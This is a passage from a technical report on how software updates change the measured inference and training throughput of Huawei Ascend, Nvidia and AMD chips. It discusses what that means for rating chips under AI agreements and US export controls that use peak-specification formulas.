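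That share is large compared with the 17% of computing time that the equivalent kernel took in the Shenzhen team's profile of DeepSeek-V4-Pro on the 910C. At 17%, speeding up the kernel by a factor of 2 to 6 would make the computation about 9 to 17% faster. The whole step would gain less, because the chips also spend time communicating. Huawei may have tested longer texts, on which attention takes more of the time, or counted improvements to related operators. Huawei doesn't define "model efficiency", so the factor of 1.5 may not refer to tokens per second.

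Further work on the same operator speeds up the model less and less. After the sixfold speed-up, the operator's share of the running time falls from 40% to 10%, so a second sixfold speed-up would make the model only 9% faster. A software team can keep finding large gains only by moving on to other operators. A large operator gain in one release is therefore a poor basis for forecasting the next change in a chip's rating.

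The same calculation gives a small gain for standard attention. If its backward pass took 20% of a step, making that pass 10% faster would shorten the step by just under 2%.

Block-sparse attention divides the relations between tokens into blocks and skips most of them. With 90% of the computation skipped, the operator would run ten times as fast if the chip did the rest at its usual rate. Huawei reports a fivefold speedup, so the chip does the remaining arithmetic at about half its usual rate, and its utilization within the operator falls.

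Huawei also reports that the video-generation models Wan2.2 and HunyuanVideo 1.5 ran 1.7 and 1.5 times as fast, respectively, with 70% of the attention computation skipped. Skipping that much can make the attention operator at most 3.3 times as fast, unless the chip does the remaining work more efficiently than before. Under that limit, attention must have taken at least 59% of the original running time in Wan2.2 and 48% in HunyuanVideo 1.5, which is plausible because videos produce very long sequences. But skipping computation can change the resulting video, so parties to an agreement would have to decide whether a rating test may use it.

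### Open code and mixed versions

Once outsiders can change CANN's code, Huawei's release notes no longer fully describe what the chips can do. Huawei encourages owners to tune the software for their own workloads, and an owner may get faster kernels from a university, another company or its own engineers. Owners can also keep these improvements private, which makes them harder for an inspector to find.

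Owners can install new CANN operators without replacing the whole stack, which should shorten the delay between an improvement and its use. Huawei lists the 9.0.0 operator package as compatible with the 8.5.2 toolkit, which contains much of the rest of CANN, and the 8.5.2 operators as compatible with the 9.0.0 toolkit. These two versions alone allow four combinations of operators and toolkit, and CANN 9.0.0 also works with six series of drivers.

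Owners moving to CANN 8.5.0 also had to install matching versions of Huawei's PyTorch extension and its MindSpeed training framework, so a laboratory in the middle of a long run might have delayed the upgrade. Huawei plans to remove several older attention and matrix functions from versions released after March 30, 2027. Developers who use those functions will have to change their code or stay on older versions.

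Many versions are therefore likely to be in use at the same time. The Triton-Ascend guide offers a choice of five CANN versions, from 8.2.RC1 to 8.5.0. Suppose a release makes a model run 1.5 times as fast and a country installs it on half of its chips. The country's total throughput on that model rises by 25%. Inspectors would put the gain at 50% if they rated every chip as if it ran the new release, and would find no gain if they tested only machines with the old one.

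### DeepSeek's libraries of September 2026

On September 30, 2026, DeepSeek released Ascend versions of the software it had already published for Nvidia chips. DeepGEMM-Ascend multiplies matrices. DeepEP-Ascend sends tokens to the experts of a mixture-of-experts model and combines their outputs. Three smaller libraries handle attention, the selection of relevant entries, and simple vector operations. DeepSeek also added support for the Ascend 950 to TileLang, a language for writing kernels that manages many hardware details for the programmer.

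DeepSeek says DeepGEMM-Ascend reached 99.8% of the 950DT's theoretical BF16 throughput under certain conditions (マイナビニュース, *DeepSeek、Huawei Ascend向けAI基盤をオープンソース化。NVIDIA CUDA依存低減へ*, 2026). It also says, more broadly, that its components came close to the hardware's limits in several key test cases (龙, *对标英伟达CUDA！DeepSeek开源昇腾版“AI工具箱”，性能接近硬件上限*). Developers usually choose test cases that matter to their own models, and other matrix sizes may run more slowly.

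Near-perfect matrix multiplication would also speed up a whole model less than the figure suggests. If matrix multiplication took 40% of a model's running time and already ran at 90% of peak, raising it to 99.8% would make the operation about 11% faster and the model about 4% faster. The Shenzhen team likewise found little left to gain in ordinary matrix multiplication on the 910C.

Owners of 910 chips may get little from the release. DeepSeek developed and tested DeepGEMM-Ascend and DeepEP-Ascend on the 950, according to Tom's Hardware's *DeepSeek and Huawei release open-source Ascend AI programming tools*. Programmers could already use TileLang on earlier Ascend chips through adapters, but its new native support is for the 950. CANN 9.0.0 makes it easier to move code from A2 and A3 machines to the 950PR, where many of the old programming functions still work. Moving code in the other direction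 is probably harder, because CANN 9.0.0 introduced number formats and programming modes specifically for the 950PR.

DeepSeek's involvement may still help the 950's software mature faster. *The Huawei-DeepSeek Symbiosis* (Shan and Patel, 2026), written for the semiconductor research firm SemiAnalysis, describes an exchange in which Huawei supplies chips and basic software, and DeepSeek supplies demanding models and engineers. Shan and Patel expect DeepSeek to rely mainly on Huawei's stack by 2028, or even 2027. DeepGEMM-Ascend also keeps the programming interface of the Nvidia version, so developers can move existing programs to Ascend with fewer changes.

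### DeepInfer in production

On December 1, 2026, DeepSeek released the Ascend code of DeepInfer, the software it uses for inference (running a finished model for users). In the first stage of inference, prefill, the chip processes the user's text, many tokens at a time. In the second, decoding, it produces the answer one token at a time. Prefill depends mostly on arithmetic speed, while decoding depends more on how fast the chip can read the model from memory.

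TechNode's *DeepSeek opens production inference code for Huawei Ascend chips* (2026) reports figures that DeepSeek published from two hours of its own service, which ran DeepSeek V4.1 Flash on Ascend 950 hardware. Requests averaged about 98,000 input tokens. The median wait for the first token was 277 milliseconds, and each stream then produced about 138 tokens per second.

The figure of 138 tokens per second is the speed of one user's stream. It is a poor measure of a chip's total output, because each chip contributes to many streams at once. The headline of 凤凰网's *DeepSeek开源昇腾推理代码* (2026) attributes the figure to a single card, but the article correctly describes it as the speed of one stream.

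凤凰网 also reports prefill throughput of 26,030 tokens per second per card without the cache and 929,600 with it. The cache stores results for text already processed, such as the earlier part of a conversation. During the two hours, it supplied 97.2% of input tokens, so the chips processed only 2.8%. Dividing 26,030 by 0.028 gives almost exactly 929,600. The cache therefore multiplied the apparent throughput by about 36 without making the chips compute faster. In a rating test, the parties would need to turn the cache off or set how much of the text repeats.

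TecnoAndroid's *Huawei Ascend 950DT* reports that decoding throughput rose 2.75-fold, from 2,469 to about 6,800 tokens per second per card. The faster result used CANN 9.3 and late-November improvements to DeepSeek's communication and attention libraries. DeepSeek also spread the model's experts over 64 cards instead of 32, so each card holds fewer experts and can process more tokens each time it reads one from memory. *DeepSeekV4 1.6T Day 0 to Day 43 Performance Over Time* (Shan, Quilici and Chen, 2026) describes the same effect on Nvidia systems.

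The factor of 2.75 thus reflects both better software and the use of more chips of the same type together. Inspectors who tested only 32 cards would miss part of the increase. The faster decoding result also had a per-user speed of 212 tokens per second, compared with 138 in the two-hour record, so the two sets of figures probably come from different tests.

DeepSeek published figures for the 950DT and a second chip. 联合早报's *DeepSeek公开华为晶片推理数据 国产算力商业化提速* calls the second chip an unnamed rival product, while TecnoAndroid identifies it as a Blackwell-class Nvidia chip. The table shows how the 950DT compares with Blackwell on four measures. The peak, decoding and prefill figures come from TecnoAndroid, and the revenue figure comes from 联合早报.

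| Measure | 950DT as a share of a Blackwell chip |
|---|---|
| Peak 8-bit throughput | 17% |
| Decoding at the same response speed | About 30% |
| Prefill without the cache | 33% |
| Revenue per card per hour at the same prices | About 37% |

A negotiator could thus count a 950DT as roughly a sixth of a Blackwell chip or more than a third, depending on the measure. Memory bandwidth explains part of the difference between the two ratios. TecnoAndroid reports 4 terabytes per second for the 950DT, half of the Nvidia chip's 8, and this helps the 950DT in decoding. DeepSeek's chief executive, Liang Wenfeng, had roughly equated four Ascends with one Blackwell.

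The prefill result is harder to explain. If the 950DT has 17% of the Nvidia chip's peak throughput but does 33% of its work, its utilization is about twice as high, even though its less mature software would be expected to use the hardware less efficiently. The two systems may have handled different traffic or aimed for different response times, since the Nvidia system's median time to first token was shorter, at 205 milliseconds. Even so, the result is a reason not to assume that Ascend chips always have more room to improve.

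Revenue is a less suitable basis for a rating because it depends on DeepSeek's prices and on the mix of input, cached and output tokens. 联合早报 adds that DeepSeek did not disclose what the chips cost to buy, power or maintain, so the comparison doesn't show which is cheaper to run.

According to 聯合新聞網's *DeepSeek開源華為昇騰生產級推理程式碼 已跑起DeepSeek V4.1*, the Ascend version of DeepInfer requires an Ascend 950 and CANN 9.3, so it does not work on the 910 series. Anyone with that hardware can run the published code on a fixed set of requests. Reproducing the full service would also take a cache system, load balancing and other components that DeepSeek left out of the release.

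### Outside measurements of the 950

Shan and Patel tested the compute and memory performance of an Ascend 950PR with 28 matrix units and 128 gigabytes of memory. One test timed parallel chains of memory reads, in which each read gives the address of the next. With up to 18 chains, a read took about 134 nanoseconds. The time rose to 182 nanoseconds with 56 chains and jumped to 391 with 64. The chip has two vector cores for each matrix unit, 56 in all, so with 64 chains, some had to wait for a free core.

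An inspector could use a test like this to find out which version of a chip is in a machine. Many chips leave the factory with defects or miss their targets for power and speed, so Huawei sells several versions of the 950 with different numbers of working cores. Unlike Nvidia, it also varies the memory. The 910B also has variants, named 910B1 to 910B4.

Versions of the same Ascend chip differ enough in peak throughput to affect a rating. Lockwood, who compiles Ascend specifications, lists the Atlas 350, a card that uses a 950PR with 28 matrix units, at a peak of 425 TFLOP/s in 16-bit arithmetic, 804 in 8-bit and 1,561 in 4-bit. He also lists versions of the 950DT with 28, 32 and 36 units. Scaling the card's 8-bit figure from 28 units to 36 gives 1,034 TFLOP/s, which matches TecnoAndroid's figure for the 950DT. Scaling the 4-bit figure gives about 2,000, which is Epoch AI's figure for the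 950PR. A 36-unit version therefore has a peak about 29% higher than a 28-unit version sold under the same name.

These tests do not confirm DeepSeek's figure of 99.8%, which is for the 950DT. Shan and his colleagues at SemiAnalysis separately analyzed how Huawei's software ran DeepSeek V4 on the 950DT at the model's release in April 2026, including how well the software overlapped computation with communication. DeepSeek published its Ascend libraries months later.

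The 950 needs its own ratings, regardless of software updates. Huawei planned to bring the 950DT into its cloud service in August 2026, according to TrendForce's *Huawei Brings Forward Ascend 950DT Deployment to August* (2026), so few were in use before then. CANN 9.0.0 introduced 8-bit and 4-bit floating-point formats for the 950PR. Huawei reports that one sorting operator runs more than 1.5 times as fast on the 950PR as on Atlas A3 machines. An agreement that counted that gain as software maturation would wrongly credit it to the owners of older chips.

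### The 60% estimate for the 910C

In early 2025, an estimate circulated that the 910C delivered 60% of the H100's inference performance. It predates CANN 9 and DeepSeek's Ascend libraries, so it is now mainly of historical interest. A single percentage is also hard to update because the ratio depends on the model, number format, text length and how quickly users expect an answer.

Later tests of the same generation measure response time. The documentation of SGLang, open-source software for running language models, gives results for DeepSeek-R1 on 32 Atlas A3 cards. With 8-bit integers, each stream received a new token every 19 or 20 milliseconds, or about 50 per second. For the later DeepSeek-V3.2, with an input of 128,000 tokens, the time per token was 26 milliseconds. Calculating throughput per chip would also require knowing how many streams the cards served at once, and a comparison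 with the H100 would require running the same test on it.

The matched training tests by He and colleagues compare Ascend 910 chips with H100s more directly, but training uses the hardware differently from inference. No published test appears to show whether the 910C now delivers more or less than 60% of an H100's inference throughput.

No one outside Huawei appears to have published a test of its speed claims for CANN 9.0.0 on A2 and A3 machines. An owner of 910 chips could run such a test fairly easily, because Huawei still allows the 8.5.2 and 9.0.0 operators to run with the same toolkit.

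## Nvidia and AMD chips in repeated public benchmarks

Outside tests of software updates are much easier to find for Nvidia and AMD chips than for Huawei's. Two public benchmarks retest the same chips as their software changes. The industry consortium MLCommons publishes a new round of MLPerf inference tests about every six months, and SemiAnalysis runs its InferenceX tests almost continuously.

Gains from software updates vary widely. Nvidia's H200 gained nothing in four months on one InferenceX test, while AMD's MI355X became more than 100 times as fast in 26 days on another. Most of the difference comes from how new the chip and the model were. The throughput ratio between AMD and Nvidia chips also changes, sometimes within a week.

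### MLPerf results for Nvidia chips

Chipmakers, server makers and cloud companies run the MLPerf tests on their own systems and submit the results. The training tests measure how fast a system can train a model to a target accuracy (Koparkar, 2026, *NVIDIA Sweeps MLPerf Training and Endpoints as Vera Rubin Debuts*). The inference tests measure throughput in several scenarios. In the offline scenario, all requests are available from the start, so the system can process them in whatever order keeps it busiest. In the server scenario, requests arrive over time and the system has to answer within set time limits.

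Nvidia's figures from earlier rounds show unchanged chips getting faster. The A100 eventually trained models up to 2.5 times as fast as in its first round. The H100's training speed rose 17% in six months and, with 512 chips working together, up to 27% in a year. Its inference throughput on Meta's Llama 2 70B rose by half in a year. A negotiator still relying on the earlier results a year later would have underrated the H100 by about a fifth in training and a third in inference.

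The inference gain in 2026 was larger. Nvidia compared the v5.1 results of its GB300 NVL72, a rack that links 72 Blackwell Ultra chips, with its v6.0 results six months later. The table gives tokens per second per chip.

| Model and scenario | v5.1 | v6.0 | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1, server | 2,907 | 8,064 | 2.77 times |
| DeepSeek-R1, offline | 5,842 | 9,821 | 1.68 times |
| Llama 3.1 405B, server | 170 | 259 | 1.52 times |
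| Llama 3.1 405B, offline | 224 | 271 | 1.21 times |

Nvidia's table lists the 2.77-fold gain for the GB300, but some secondary accounts name the wrong chip. AI Beat (2026) attributes the gain to the B200, an earlier Blackwell chip, and to MLPerf's Interactive scenario, which sets stricter limits on response time. That scenario was new for DeepSeek-R1 in v6.0, so there was no earlier result to improve on. The record belongs to the cloud company Nebius, whose *MLPerf® Inference v6.0* lists 64,510 tokens per second on eight GB300 chips, or 8,064 each, and 51,693 on eight B200s. A full rack of 72 GB300s produced almost as much per chip, 7,994 tokens per second.

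For both models, throughput improved much more in the server scenario than in the offline one. In v5.1, the GB300 delivered half as many DeepSeek-R1 tokens per second in the server scenario as offline, and in v6.0 it delivered 82% as many. For Llama 3.1 405B, the share rose from 76% to 96%. Much of the server gain was therefore throughput the chip could already deliver offline, when no user was waiting.

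That source of improvement is running out. Offline throughput is a rough upper limit on server throughput, so the DeepSeek-R1 server result can rise by only about another 22% unless the offline result rises too. Nebius's server result on OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B model did exceed its offline result, by about 5%.

Reports on the next round, v6.1, suggest that the GB300 did level off on this test. According to electrikman.ru's *NVIDIA Vera Rubin NVL72 впервые протестировали в MLPerf Inference 6.1* (2026), the best DeepSeek-R1 server result per chip in September was 5.7 times the best of a year earlier. The new record probably belongs to Vera Rubin, Nvidia's next generation, and is about 16,600 tokens per second if the GB300 held the earlier one. HardverFokusz.hu's *MLPerf Inference v6.1* (2026) puts Vera Rubin's throughput on DeepSeek-R1 at 1.95 times the GB300's, while electrikman.ru puts it at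 "up to" 2.5 times. The GB300 would then have delivered between 6,600 and 8,500 tokens per second in September, at most about 5% more than in April. This estimate is rough because neither report gives the scenario for its comparison.

HardverFokusz.hu also reports that Nvidia's software raised performance by up to 1.6 times between v6.0 and v6.1. If the estimate for the GB300 is right, that gain was on a different test. Intel, whose chips are much slower, improved its results by up to 36% over the same period, according to Hardwareluxx's *MLPerf Inference v6.1*.

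In v6.0, the cloud companies Nebius and CoreWeave each ran the DeepSeek-R1 server scenario on eight GB300s. Nebius reached 8,064 tokens per second per chip, 45% more than CoreWeave's 5,574. In the offline scenario, CoreWeave was slightly ahead, with 9,821 to Nebius's 9,543. CoreWeave had doubled its server result since v5.1, six months earlier, so the GB300's server throughput rose by a factor of either 2 or 2.77 over that period, depending on whose results one uses. An agreement that rated the GB300 by the best published result would credit CoreWeave with throughput it did not get in the server scenario.

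### How the software raised throughput

Nvidia attributes its server and offline gains on DeepSeek-R1 to two kinds of software change, both of which raise utilization. Its engineers wrote faster kernels and merged some of them, and they improved how the software divides the attention computation among chips. Each chip, or group of chips, computes attention for its own set of requests. If one gets longer texts than the others, the others have to wait for it, so balancing the requests reduces the wait.

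AI Beat credits the 2.77-fold gain partly to processing prompts and generating answers on separate chips. Nvidia instead lists that technique under the new Interactive scenario, along with wide expert parallelism and multi-token prediction. All three are now common in fast inference services and affect later comparisons between Nvidia and AMD.

Disaggregated serving puts prefill (processing the prompt) and decoding (producing the answer) on separate groups of chips. When the same chips do both, each new prompt interrupts the answers in progress. Separating the two stages lets engineers tune each group for its own stage, which raises utilization as long as the groups are the right size for the traffic. If users start sending much shorter prompts, some of the prefill chips will sit idle.

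Wide expert parallelism spreads a model's experts over more chips, as DeepSeek did when it moved from 32 to 64 cards on the Ascend 950DT. This also raises utilization, but only for owners with enough chips on a fast network.

Multi-token prediction uses arithmetic capacity that ordinary decoding leaves unused. In ordinary decoding, the chip reads the model's weights from memory to produce one more token for each user, and its arithmetic units are idle for much of that time. With multi-token prediction, the software guesses the next few tokens, up to three in Nvidia's version, and the full model checks them together, so the chip reads the weights only once for the whole group.

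Suppose the software guesses three tokens at each step and an average of 1.5 are correct. Each step then produces 2.5 tokens instead of one, so throughput rises 2.5-fold if the step takes no longer than before. The model has to process four tokens per step, so the chip does four times as much arithmetic, and more than a third of it is wasted. MFU counts only the operations that the output requires, so it would rise 2.5-fold. A measure of how busy the arithmetic units were would rise fourfold and overstate the gain.

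The test rules can affect a chip's rating as much as new software does. The expanded DeepSeek-R1 test in v6.0 includes an interactive scenario that permits speculative decoding, which means guessing tokens and then checking them, according to MLCommons (2026). The test text can also affect the rating, because guesses are more often right when the text is predictable.

MLCommons also replaces its tests often. Five of the eleven data-center tests in v6.0 were new or updated, so few models have a long record. InferenceX shows in more detail how quickly software changes throughput.

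### Software changes in InferenceX

InferenceX measures throughput per chip at different service speeds. Service speed, which SemiAnalysis calls interactivity, is the number of tokens per second each user receives. A chip that serves many users at once produces more tokens in total, but each user gets them more slowly. In an example from SemiAnalysis' *InferenceX Articles*, raising the service speed from about 25 to 260 tokens per second cut throughput per chip from about 5,900 to 200. Each chip's result is therefore a curve, and parties to an agreement would have to choose a point on it.

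*InferenceX v2* (Patel, Quilici and Shan, 2026) tracked several chips between October 2025 and February 2026, using three competing programs for serving language models: SGLang, vLLM and Nvidia's TensorRT-LLM.

| Chip and software | Model | Period | Change in throughput per chip |
|---|---|---|---|
| AMD MI355X, SGLang | DeepSeek-R1 | Less than two months | Up to 2 times |
| Nvidia B200, SGLang | DeepSeek-R1 | Since October | 2 times at some service speeds |
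| Nvidia GB200, TensorRT-LLM | DeepSeek-R1 | Just over a month | Up 20% at maximum throughput |
| Nvidia H200, TensorRT-LLM | DeepSeek-R1 | Four months | None |
| AMD MI325X, vLLM | GPT-OSS-120B | Since October 5 | Fell after a change of software image |

The H200's throughput stayed flat because its software had been good from the beginning. Patel and colleagues say the chip was already close to its theoretical peak on this workload. The B200 belongs to the next generation, and its SGLang software still had room for improvement.

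The MI325X became slower because SemiAnalysis switched from AMD's own version of vLLM to the official software image, a ready-made copy of the serving program with everything it needs to run. The official image lacked some of the improvements in AMD's version. The same switch made the MI300X, an older AMD chip, slightly faster.

SemiAnalysis could not switch to the official version of vLLM for the MI355X because that version, 0.15.1, crashed on the chip, so the tests still used AMD's adaptation of version 0.10.1. An agreement that required official releases would have left inspectors unable to rate AMD's best chip with vLLM in February 2026. If the agreement had allowed AMD's version, the MI325X would have kept a higher rating than users of the official image could reach.

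### The MI355X on newly released models

A later series of tests shows how fast a chip's throughput on a new model can rise. Alibaba released Qwen3.5, a mixture-of-experts model with 397 billion parameters, in February 2026. SemiAnalysis' *AMD MI355X Qwen3.5 397B-A17B Inference* (2026) reports tests on the MI355X four days after the release and again in April and May. All three tests used 8-bit numbers, inputs of about 8,000 tokens and outputs of about 1,000. The table gives throughput per chip in tokens per second.

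| Service speed (tokens per second per user) | February | April | May | Gain, February to May |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 1,259 | 3,906 | 4,861 | 3.9 times |
| 30 | 859 | 3,278 | 4,449 | 5.2 times |
| 40 | 192 | 2,476 | 3,660 | 19 times |
| 50 | Out of reach | 1,765 | 2,959 | – |
| Highest throughput at any speed | 1,288 | 5,099 | 6,409 | 5.0 times |

Peak throughput rose fivefold between February and May, from about 1,300 to 6,400 tokens per second, but the two peaks were measured at different speeds per user. Each user received 19 tokens per second at the February peak and fewer than 12 at the May peak, because every chip was handling eight times as many requests. At a constant 20 tokens per second per user, throughput rose 3.9-fold.

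The 19-fold gain at 40 tokens per second is misleading for another reason: the February software could barely exceed that speed even with only four requests spread over eight chips, so the comparison starts from a point where the old software was almost useless. Parties could avoid both distortions by choosing a service speed that every chip in the test reaches comfortably.

The configuration also changed. The software split each of the model's matrices across eight chips in February, and across two or four in April and May. The Shenzhen team had also gained from splitting matrices across fewer chips when it trained on Ascend.

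SemiAnalysis attributes most of the overall rise to three code changes, but their reported effects are too small to explain that much of it. In the programmers' own tests, the changes raised throughput by 30%, 4.6% and 1.9%, or about 39% combined, whereas throughput at 20 tokens per second per user had already tripled by April. The new configuration and other changes in the releases probably contributed more, although the programmers tested each code change under different conditions.

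The comparison between April and May is fairer because the chips, the number format and the available ways of splitting the model stayed the same. With identical settings and the same number of simultaneous requests, the newer software raised throughput by 18 to 26% in about a month. When each user's speed was held constant, the gain was 24 to 68%. This gain is larger because faster software lets the owner add users until each one's speed falls back to the old level. An inspector who fixed the number of requests would miss this additional gain.

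By August, the MI355X had reached a peak of 24,512 tokens per second per chip on Qwen3.5, according to SemiAnalysis' *Running Qwen3.5 on MI355X*. That is almost four times the May figure, but the increase may not be due to software alone, because the peak comes from a wider set of tests that included 4-bit numbers and systems of several machines.

The most extreme case is DeepSeek-V4-Pro. The day after the model's release in April 2026, the MI355X produced 20.4 tokens per second per chip. Less than four weeks later, it produced 2,256, or 110.5 times as many, according to SemiAnalysis' *MI355X DeepSeek-V4-Pro on SGLang* (2026). AMD advertises a more than 100-fold improvement "on the same silicon", which is true, but the gain was so large mainly because the software had barely worked at first. Part of it also came from switching to 4-bit weights.

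A single software fix can greatly increase throughput on a new model. Throughput for Kimi K2.5 on the MI355X rose 7.7-fold in 25 days after programmers fixed how vLLM selected attention kernels, according to SemiAnalysis. A rating made in the first weeks after a model's release would mostly reflect which vendor's engineers had started earlier.

### New and mature combinations

Software updates generally raise throughput more when the chip or model is new than when both are mature. The GB300's throughput on DeepSeek-R1 rose 2.77-fold between its first and second MLPerf rounds. Salvator reports in *NVIDIA Blackwell Ultra Sets the Bar in New MLPerf Inference Benchmark* that the system's first results came less than half a year after Nvidia introduced it. DeepSeek-R1 was also new to the benchmark. On Llama 3.1 405B, an older model, the same chip's throughput rose 1.52-fold. The H200, from the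 generation before Blackwell, showed no gain on DeepSeek-R1 with TensorRT-LLM.

There are exceptions in both directions. The H100 was no longer new when it gained 50% in a year on Llama 2 70B, while AMD's older MI300X gained only marginally on GPT-OSS-120B. Since AMD's software is generally less mature than Nvidia's, the MI300X should have had more room to improve than the H200. But such improvements take engineering work, and AMD's engineers were probably giving priority to the MI355X.

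A chip's software can also be mature at one service speed but not at another. TileRT, a program for very fast responses, combines all the steps of decoding into one kernel that stays on the chip, instead of starting and stopping thousands of small ones. In August 2026, SemiAnalysis reported that TileRT delivered 340 tokens per second to a single user on eight B200s, running GLM-5.1 in 8-bit. The fastest earlier result at that precision was 113.6 tokens per second, on the newer B300.

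TileRT's advantage would not show in most ratings. It can serve only one request at a time, and each B200 running it produced about 160 tokens per second. Conventional software on the GB300 produced about 240 per chip while giving each user 154 tokens per second. TileRT also supports few models, because programmers have to adapt it to each new model design. Still, Xiaomi and the Chinese AI company Z.ai already use it for premium services on GPUs, so owners can benefit from it outside the benchmark.

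Testing with a newer model can lower the ratings of mature chips. SemiAnalysis reports that Nvidia's Hopper generation, which includes the H100 and H200, struggles to serve Kimi K3 at all. If the parties used Kimi K3 as their next test model, Hopper's rating would fall sharply without any change in the chips or their software.

### How the AMD-to-Nvidia ratio moves

If both chips run the same test on two dates, the change in their conversion ratio depends only on the two gains:

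r(t₂) / r(t₁) = G_AMD / G_Nvidia

G is a chip's throughput on the second date divided by its throughput on the first. For DeepSeek-R1 in 4-bit with SGLang, Patel and colleagues report that the MI355X gained up to 2-fold from December 2025 to January 2026, while the B200 made only minor improvements over a similar period. If the B200 gained 5% (G = 1.05), the MI355X's throughput relative to the B200's rose by a factor of up to 2 / 1.05, or about 1.9. An MI355X rated at half a B200 in December would then have been rated at up to about 0.95 of one in January.

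The starting value of one half is only an example, because Patel and colleagues describe how much each chip improved, not the ratio between them. The result also depends on the dates compared. From October to February, B200 throughput with SGLang doubled at some service speeds, so a comparison over those four months could show a much smaller shift toward AMD, or none.

In August 2026, the MI355X matched the B200 in performance per dollar on DeepSeek-V4-Pro, in a test that replayed real coding sessions. Improvements to vLLM changed the ranking in less than a week, according to SemiAnalysis' *DeepSeek V4 Pro on AgentX*. If the hourly cost of the two chips stayed the same that week, the change came from throughput alone.

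The ratio also depends on the serving software. With separate prefill and decoding in 8-bit, Patel and colleagues found the MI355X roughly equal to the B200 when both ran SGLang, but the B200 pulled ahead when it ran TensorRT-LLM. AMD did worse in 4-bit. Its optimizations worked well individually, but combining 4-bit numbers with separate prefill and wide expert parallelism gave poor results. Even with multi-token prediction, the MI355X barely beat a B200 running without it on SGLang, the slower of the B200's two software options.

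The throughput ratio between two chips can depend heavily on service speed. SemiAnalysis' *DeepSeekv4 Pro 0813 1.6T · Performance per Dollar* compares the cost per million tokens on AMD's MI355X and Nvidia's GB200 at three speeds. The MI355X cost 5.4 times as much at the slowest speed ($0.054 against $0.010), 1.4 times as much at the middle speed, and only 6% more at the fastest. Each chip's hourly cost is the same at every speed, so the throughput ratio must have changed about fivefold between the slowest and fastest speeds.

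Hourly costs also make it possible to calculate the ratio itself:

throughput per chip = hourly cost / (3,600 × cost per token)

SemiAnalysis gives a cost of $0.12 per million tokens for the MI355X and $0.02 for the GB300 on the same model at 97 tokens per second per user. The hourly costs are $1.50 for the MI355X and $2.31 for the GB300. The MI355X therefore delivered roughly a tenth of the GB300's throughput, though rounding in the $0.02 figure could change that ratio considerably.

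Other tests in 2026 gave very different ratios. StorageReview reports AMD's results from MLPerf v6.0, and Signal65's *AMD Instinct MI355X vs NVIDIA B200* (2026) covers three newer models.

| Nvidia chip | Test | MI355X throughput as a share of the Nvidia chip's |
|---|---|---|
| B300 | Llama 2 70B, MLPerf v6.0 | 92% offline, 93% server, 104% interactive |
| B200 | GPT-OSS-120B, Signal65 | Median 130%, range 110–225% |
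| B200 | Qwen3-Next-80B, Signal65 | Median 127%, range 106–254% |
| B200 | Kimi-K2.6, Signal65 | Median 86%, range 76–196% |
| GB300 | DeepSeek-V4-Pro at 97 tokens per second per user, InferenceX | Roughly 10% |

The B300 and GB300 both use Blackwell Ultra chips, yet an MI355X would count as about one Blackwell Ultra chip by the first row and a tenth of one by the last. Part of the difference comes from the systems around the chips, since the GB300 rack links 72 chips closely, while the standard B200 and B300 servers link eight. Comparing the GB200 rack with the B200 server shows how much this can matter, because their chips belong to the same generation. Patel and colleagues found that each GB200 produced almost three times as many tokens as a B200 at 60 tokens per second per user, but had almost no advantage at 130. At higher speeds, the chips serve fewer requests at a time, so eight are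 enough for the work.

Memory explains some of the variation in Signal65's results. The B200 was usually faster on Kimi-K2.6, but the MI355X led by up to 1.96 times when serving many users with long texts, because its memory can hold more data. A rating test with short prompts would not show that advantage.

MLPerf provides few direct ratios of this kind. Nvidia, AMD and Intel submit results for different systems, models and scenarios, so the results are only partly comparable (The Decoder, *Nvidia sets new MLPerf records with 288 GPUs*, 2026). In v6.1, a cluster of 512 AMD MI355X chips had the highest total throughput on DeepSeek-R1. Nvidia's GB300 and GB200 systems in that round had 288 chips, so this ranking does not show which chip was faster.

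### Whether ordinary users get the gains

Vendors put a great deal of work into these tests. Patel and colleagues thank dozens of AMD engineers for help with InferenceX, and many at Nvidia who helped tune and check the configurations. A typical owner does not have that help. All three code changes for Qwen3.5 work only with a setting that turns on AMD's own kernels, so someone who installed the new release without that setting would not have got the improvements. AMD made its rapid progress on DeepSeek-V4-Pro in a separate branch of SGLang, so users of the standard release would not have got those improvements either.

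Uneven tuning can bias the ratio between two chips' throughput. Artificial Analysis, which also publishes hardware tests, lets vendors submit configurations and builds its own when they do not. In its first results for DeepSeek-V4-Pro, Nvidia had tuned the B300 and GB300, while Artificial Analysis had configured AMD's MI355X itself. Artificial Analysis discloses who prepared each configuration, and inspectors would need the same information.

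Other companies can reproduce at least some of the tuned results. In MLPerf v6.0, AMD's partners came within 4% of AMD's own results, according to NAND Research's *MLPerf 6.0 Inference*. These partners included Dell, Oracle and Cisco, which have much more expertise and closer contact with AMD than most chip owners do. SemiAnalysis also publishes the InferenceX code, so a laboratory can copy a configuration as soon as it appears.

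The benchmarks may still reward tuning that helps less in actual use. Until August 2026, InferenceX used only prompts and answers of fixed length, without earlier conversation. SemiAnalysis then spent more than $3 million on a set of real coding sessions, with long histories and many repeated inputs. It added the set to the benchmark as AgentX, which it considers much closer to actual use. Much of the work in these sessions is storing and reusing earlier text, so a vendor that had tuned its software only for the old tests could fall behind its competitors when the parties switched to the new one.

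## US export controls and draft AI agreements that rate chips by peak specification

Parties to an agreement could stop software updates from changing the conversion ratio by leaving software out of the ratings. The United States has done this in its export controls since 1991. Exporters calculate a score for each computer or chip from its hardware specifications, so faster software doesn't change the score. A detailed draft of an international AI agreement counts chips the same way.

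The drawback of scoring chips by peak specification is that every chip counts at its peak throughput, even if the software available for it delivers only a fifth of that.

### Composite theoretical performance and its replacement

The Bureau of Industry and Security, which runs export controls at the US Commerce Department, began with composite theoretical performance (CTP), measured in millions of theoretical operations per second (MTOPS). In outline, the formula was:

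CTP = R₁ × L₁ + C₂ × R₂ × L₂ + C₃ × R₃ × L₃ + …

R is the theoretical rate of each processor, L adjusts it for the length of the numbers the processor handles, and C discounts each processor after the first.

As computers improved, regulators raised the threshold for national-security controls from 260 MTOPS to 2,000 in 1998, and raised it further in later years. Officials repeatedly overlooked a separate limit of 500 MTOPS in the rules on processing license applications, so it did not change, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of New Formula for Calculating Computer Performance* (2006).

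By 2006, CTP ranked computers badly. It overstated the scientific capability of ordinary microprocessors by up to a factor of two because it counted the multimedia instructions they had gained, which work on short numbers. It also undervalued vector supercomputers, which apply one instruction to a long row of numbers. Some calculations required confidential design details, and even with those details, experts could disagree about the result.

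In April 2006, the bureau switched to adjusted peak performance (APP). The Wassenaar Arrangement, a group of 40 states that coordinated their export controls, had agreed on the new formula the previous December:

APP = W₁ × R₁ + W₂ × R₂ + …

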